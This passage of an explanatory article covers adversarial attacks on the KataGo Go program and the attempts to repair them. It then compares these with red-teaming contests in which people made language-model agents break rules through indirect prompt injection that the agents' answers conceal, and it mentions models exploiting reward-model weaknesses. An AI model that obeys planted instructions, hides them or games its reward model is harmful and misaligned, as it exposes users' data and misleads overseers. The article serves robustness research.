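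For comparison, the team trained a convolutional network under the same conditions. The adversary that had learned to beat the transformer also beat this network, so the weakness it exploited wasn't unique to transformers. Both networks became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they grew stronger, but the convolutional one became vulnerable at a lower playing strength. Transformers may therefore be slightly more robust.

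These results rule out convolutional networks as the only cause. The team tested the two repairs separately, so the results don't show what would happen if a transformer also trained on ring positions. A much deeper transformer might do better too.

### What the repairs achieved

Stopping a known attack took little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the bot took 282 V100 days, while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. An old adversary is also much less useful to an attacker once the developers have trained the bot against it.

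Later successful attacks required more computation, but so did KataGo's own training. The original adversary took 2,223 V100 days, the big one 3,671 in total, and the last of the nine-round series 7,337. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the original adversary used 10% as much computation as the network it attacked, and the big adversary 9%. An attacker who already had the May 2023 adversary would have needed only the last 293 V100 days, or 0.7% of the computation behind the May 2024 network.

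The repaired bots also benefit more from search. The original adversary still won 72% of games against the unrepaired KataGo at ten million visits, while the big adversary's win rate against a repaired bot fell to 56% at 65,536 visits. But the repaired bots still need more extra search to overcome their strongest adversaries than to overcome a copy of themselves with a fixed amount of search, so they cannot reliably correct their mistakes by searching longer.

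Pelrine's attempts to copy the new attacks give some idea of how much harder they are for a person.

| Attack | Bot | Visits | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | KataGo, December 2023 | 1 | Won |
| Gift | KataGo, December 2023 | 256 and 512 | Failed several times |
| Continuous | KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Won after more than 20 attempts |
| Big | KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Won on the third attempt |
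| Cyclic | Transformer | 65,536 | Won |

The gift attack was hard to copy because it works only if KataGo rates the gift as worth playing but doesn't search far enough ahead to find the result. Pelrine could build the right shapes, but at higher search KataGo didn't offer the stones. For the continuous attack, he needed a final threat that also captured something valuable elsewhere, so that KataGo would be less likely to detect the danger to its ring.

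The big attack was much easier, and he needed only three attempts even at 4,096 visits. He had beaten the unrepaired JBXKata005 almost every time, so the repair made KataGo harder for him to beat. But a strong amateur who had studied the right game records could still beat it.

None of the repaired bots is as robust as a human. In the cyclic attacks, an amateur who took over from the bot at the right moment could almost always save the ring by capturing the group inside it first.

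### Repairs that remain untested

Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go bot completely, because each fixed attack is easy to defend against. The difficulty is producing enough different attacks, so they suggest looking for faster methods, such as *latent adversarial training*, which disturbs the numbers inside a network instead of searching for a full game that makes it fail. Nine rounds produced only a few kinds of ring, and no one knows how many a bot would need to train on to learn the general rule.

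Another option is to train against a population of opponents. In PSRO, each new player learns to beat a mixture of the players already in the pool, then joins the pool. This rewards unusual strategies that ordinary self-play might never try, much as AlphaStar's exploiters did. DeepNash, the Stratego program, instead used a training method designed to approach a Nash equilibrium. Either approach might find the cyclic attack during training and teach the program to resist it, but Tseng's team didn't test either one in Go.

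A bot could also keep learning after its release, so that attackers don't have a fixed target. On a Go server, it could train on its recent losses and stop repeating them. This would help most against someone who needs many games to find an exploit. It would do less for an open-source program like KataGo, because an attacker can download a copy, train against it in private and use the finished attack before the public version can adapt.

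### Where KataGo stands in 2026

No one appears to have published an attack test of any KataGo network released after May 2024. A larger type of network came out that month, but Tseng and colleagues didn't attack it because they would first have had to update their modified version of KataGo. It is therefore an open question whether current networks still have the cyclic weakness.

KataGo has changed considerably since then. According to its training site, the first official version to support transformers came out in July 2026, and the main training run began switching to them in August. In September, the developers wrote that training was going well, but that problems in training had probably left the transformers weaker than they should be. The site's updates don't mention rings or the gift attack.

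The new networks have higher ratings, but those ratings come from games between KataGo networks. A weakness that none of these networks exploits wouldn't show up in the games, even though the developers include a variety of networks to avoid cycles in the results.

It is reasonable to expect some version of the attack to work against current KataGo. Retrained adversaries did well against all three repaired KataGo networks that researchers attacked, and the one transformer they tested had the same weakness. But current KataGo may combine a transformer with several years of training on ring positions, and neither experiment tested that combination. Retraining the big adversary against a current network would be an obvious first test.

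## Whether these bots are still superhuman, and what follows for AI outside games

In an even game, KataGo beats everyone who plays normally, but it can lose to an amateur who knows how it misjudges rings of stones. People disagree about whether such a program is superhuman and about what its weakness implies for AI outside games.

### The dispute over the word

The online explainer *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* bases its claim on the fact that strong amateurs can beat the best programs. The title originally called Go "un-solved", but the author changed it after readers objected that a game is solved only when someone has worked out the result of perfect play. The author thinks the match score matters most, because players win by knowing things their opponents don't, wherever they learned them.

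One reader found this framing misleading because a program had found the winning strategy. Another described KataGo as strongly superhuman unless its opponent knows the weakness, which fits the results well. Even Shin Jin-seo needed a two-stone head start to win his match.

The author saw this as no different from using a computer, a friend or an obscure book to prepare for a game against the chess grandmaster Magnus Carlsen. The first reader replied that the attack on KataGo was more like querying a simulation of Carlsen millions of times and training a program to beat it, and doubted that someone who did this would have beaten Carlsen at all.

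The author cared more about what kind of weakness it was than how someone found it. Any pattern in Magnus Carlsen's mistakes would probably be useful only to another top grandmaster. If two odd opening moves gave him a stroke, nobody would say the person who played them had beaten him at chess. The cyclic attack falls between these cases, since it takes skill and a whole game of planning but works for players much weaker than KataGo. It is hard to know whether top players have similar weaknesses, because nobody can keep a person unchanged and test them millions of times.

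Humans and these bots differ more clearly in whether they adapt after a loss. One reader expected Carlsen to have an answer ready if an opponent tried the same opening again, whereas JBXKata005 kept losing to the same plan because its network didn't change between games. A human novice can learn to defend a ring from a short explanation, but KataGo's developers need months to release a retrained version, and retrained adversaries have beaten those versions too.

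### A test for consistent superhuman play

Tseng and colleagues give a precise definition of "human robust" that helps settle the dispute. In their definition, an observer who knows how a game will go chooses when a person takes over from the program. The person has ordinary skill and doesn't know what the observer knows. If the person would consistently and intentionally do much better than the program at some moments, the program isn't human robust.

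The observer chooses the moments because the person would otherwise have to predict the program's mistakes. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits. For example, some beginners waste moves capturing dead stones, which can also remove stones that an attacker needs later.

KataGo fails this test against trained adversaries, since an amateur who took over in time could save the ring. But the definition applies to a particular set of opponents, and ordinary ladder players almost never create a large, vulnerable ring, so KataGo might come close to passing against them. The explainer's author and the critics disagree mainly about which opponents should count. It is fair to call KataGo superhuman in ordinary play, but without that qualification the word suggests that no human can beat it.

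### The argument from Go to other systems

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Earlier attacks of this kind had targeted simulated robots that played below human level, so the robots' weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill, whereas KataGo was undoubtedly skilled.

Tseng and colleagues give further reasons why Go should favour the defender. An attacker can only place a stone or pass, and the bot trains against an opponent that is trying to win. The developers also had a clear first target, an attack that people understood well enough to teach a novice how to stop it. Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be even harder to achieve in open-ended tasks outside games, because none of the three repairs withstood new adversaries.

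One clear counterexample is enough to show that great strength doesn't guarantee robustness. The argument also makes a stronger claim, that other systems will be at least as hard to protect as Go bots, which is true only if Go is an easy case.

If David Wu is right that KataGo learned a simplified way of counting liberties, other systems could have similar errors. Any system that learns from examples may learn a close approximation of the right rule if the two rarely differ, and its average results would look excellent either way.

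Wang and colleagues also compare KataGo's search to methods that have language models consider alternatives or criticise their own answers. Such methods can make a system more robust, but the adversary still won most games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

### Objections to the argument

KataGo's developers trained it to win ordinary games, and Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had designed it to resist attack. The original exploit is therefore weak evidence about what a determined defender could achieve. The three repairs are only somewhat better evidence, because they were all fairly simple. The results show that robustness didn't come with strength or with a moderate amount of extra work, but they don't show whether a program built from the start to resist attack would succeed.

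The attacker could also query a frozen copy of KataGo without limit, which many real attackers can't do with their targets. A company that runs its system on its own servers can limit queries, watch for suspicious ones and change the system during an attack. Wang and colleagues reply that anyone who can run a copy of a program has this access, which covers open-source systems and some commercial ones. People who learned the finished attack didn't need this access, and some used the attack against programs other than KataGo.

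Unlimited queries can also arise without a human attacker. In their 2023 article on the Go attack, Gleave and colleagues discuss AI systems that oversee other AI systems. Developers often train a model using scores that a second model, called a reward model, gives its outputs. If the reward model has a weakness, the first model can learn to exploit it and earn high scores without doing what the developers wanted. Like the Go adversary, the first model can make many attempts against a fixed target.

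A third objection is that Go is only one game. Gleave and colleagues say that their own attack and a DeepMind team's success against AlphaZero are strong evidence that AlphaZero's approach is inherently vulnerable. But both teams attacked programs that had learned Go in similar ways, so their results are weak evidence about other kinds of AI.

Go may also be less favourable to the defender than the argument assumes. An attacker has over a hundred moves to prepare one decisive capture, and the bot must play on without help, whereas many systems outside games can stop and refer an unusual case to a person. But hidden weaknesses are not limited to Go. Researchers have known for years that changes too small for a person to notice can fool image classifiers. Most of the evidence that such weaknesses can survive in a system far above human level, however, comes from Go.

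### A paid contest against language-model agents

Language-model agents, which are chatbots that can also use tools, for example to read email or edit files, provide a test of whether the argument applies outside games. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a contest in which people competed for prizes by making agents break their rules, such as by revealing confidential information or taking a forbidden action (Gray Swan, 2025). Nearly 2,000 people took part, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*.

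*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest on the same platform. This time, participants had to plant instructions in material that the agent would read while working for someone else, and in most tasks the agent's final answer also had to hide what had happened.

| | 2025 contest | Later contest |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Nearly 2,000 | 464 |
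| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Systems beaten at least once | 22 of 22 | 13 of 13 |
| Success rate per attempt, by system | 1.47% to 6.49% | 0.5% to 8.5% |

The tasks differed too much for the two columns to show whether agents were improving. But in both contests, the low success rates make the systems look safer than they were against a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1.47% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts on the most robust system of 2025 would have a 77% chance of succeeding at least once.

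Real attempts aren't independent, and some contestants were much more successful than others. The top five in 2025 each had 924 different successes. The contest set 44 forbidden behaviours, and 924 is 44 times 21, so each of them had probably produced every behaviour in nearly every system. Each system's success rate also includes the failed attempts of these five and of everyone less skilled.

Neither group of organisers measured how often the same agents break their rules in ordinary use, so the contests can't show how much the attackers raised the failure rate. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating their figures as real-world frequencies. Their participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas a real attacker would usually have to find this out. The researchers regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks and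 did not study attacks that adapt over several turns.

Dziemian and colleagues also used the later contest to test whether more capable systems are more robust, by comparing how often attacks on each system succeeded with its score on a set of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so more capable systems tended to be slightly harder to attack. With only 13 systems, this could easily be chance, and a moderate link could also have gone undetected. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the questions, but attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

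Among Anthropic's three Claude models, the more capable ones did resist better, with attacks succeeding 1.3%, 1.0% and 0.5% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues think that the developer and its training methods matter more than capability. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also reports no uniform link between capability and robustness. This supports the modest claim from Go, though all these systems date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones may behave differently.

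There is some evidence of improvement. When Dziemian and colleagues retried a collection of successful attacks on other systems, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison favours the newer model, because some of the attacks were included because they had beaten the older one. The Go repairs also stopped old attacks much more reliably than new ones.

### Where the comparison with ladders holds and fails

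A contest's success rate, like a ladder rating, is an average over whoever took part, so a weakness that only a few people know how to exploit may barely affect it. An agent's good record with ordinary users is therefore weak evidence of how it would do against people paid to attack it.

An exploit of a game bot must be repeatable, and not every successful attack in the contests was. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the systems where they had first worked, many failed, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust system, worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. The Go adversary rarely beat programs it hadn't trained against, so attacks may transfer more easily between language models than between Go programs.

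A long period without complaints about an AI agent is even weaker evidence of robustness than a bot's long run of wins on a ladder. Ladder players are trying to beat the bot, whereas most people who use an agent want it to succeed. A ladder also records every defeat, but a user may never find out about an attack that the agent's answer conceals.

A single failure can also do more harm outside games. A bot that loses one game in 1,000 drops a few rating points, while an agent that obeys one malicious email could send private data to a stranger. Agents also face a trade-off that Go bots may not. An agent could avoid every forbidden action by refusing every request, so Gray Swan also measured how often agents refused harmless ones.

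Developers of agents have defences that a Go bot lacks. Dziemian and colleagues recommend limiting what an agent can do and keeping untrusted material from controlling its actions. For instance, a company could require a person to approve every payment, so that a successful attack on the model wouldn't be enough to move money.
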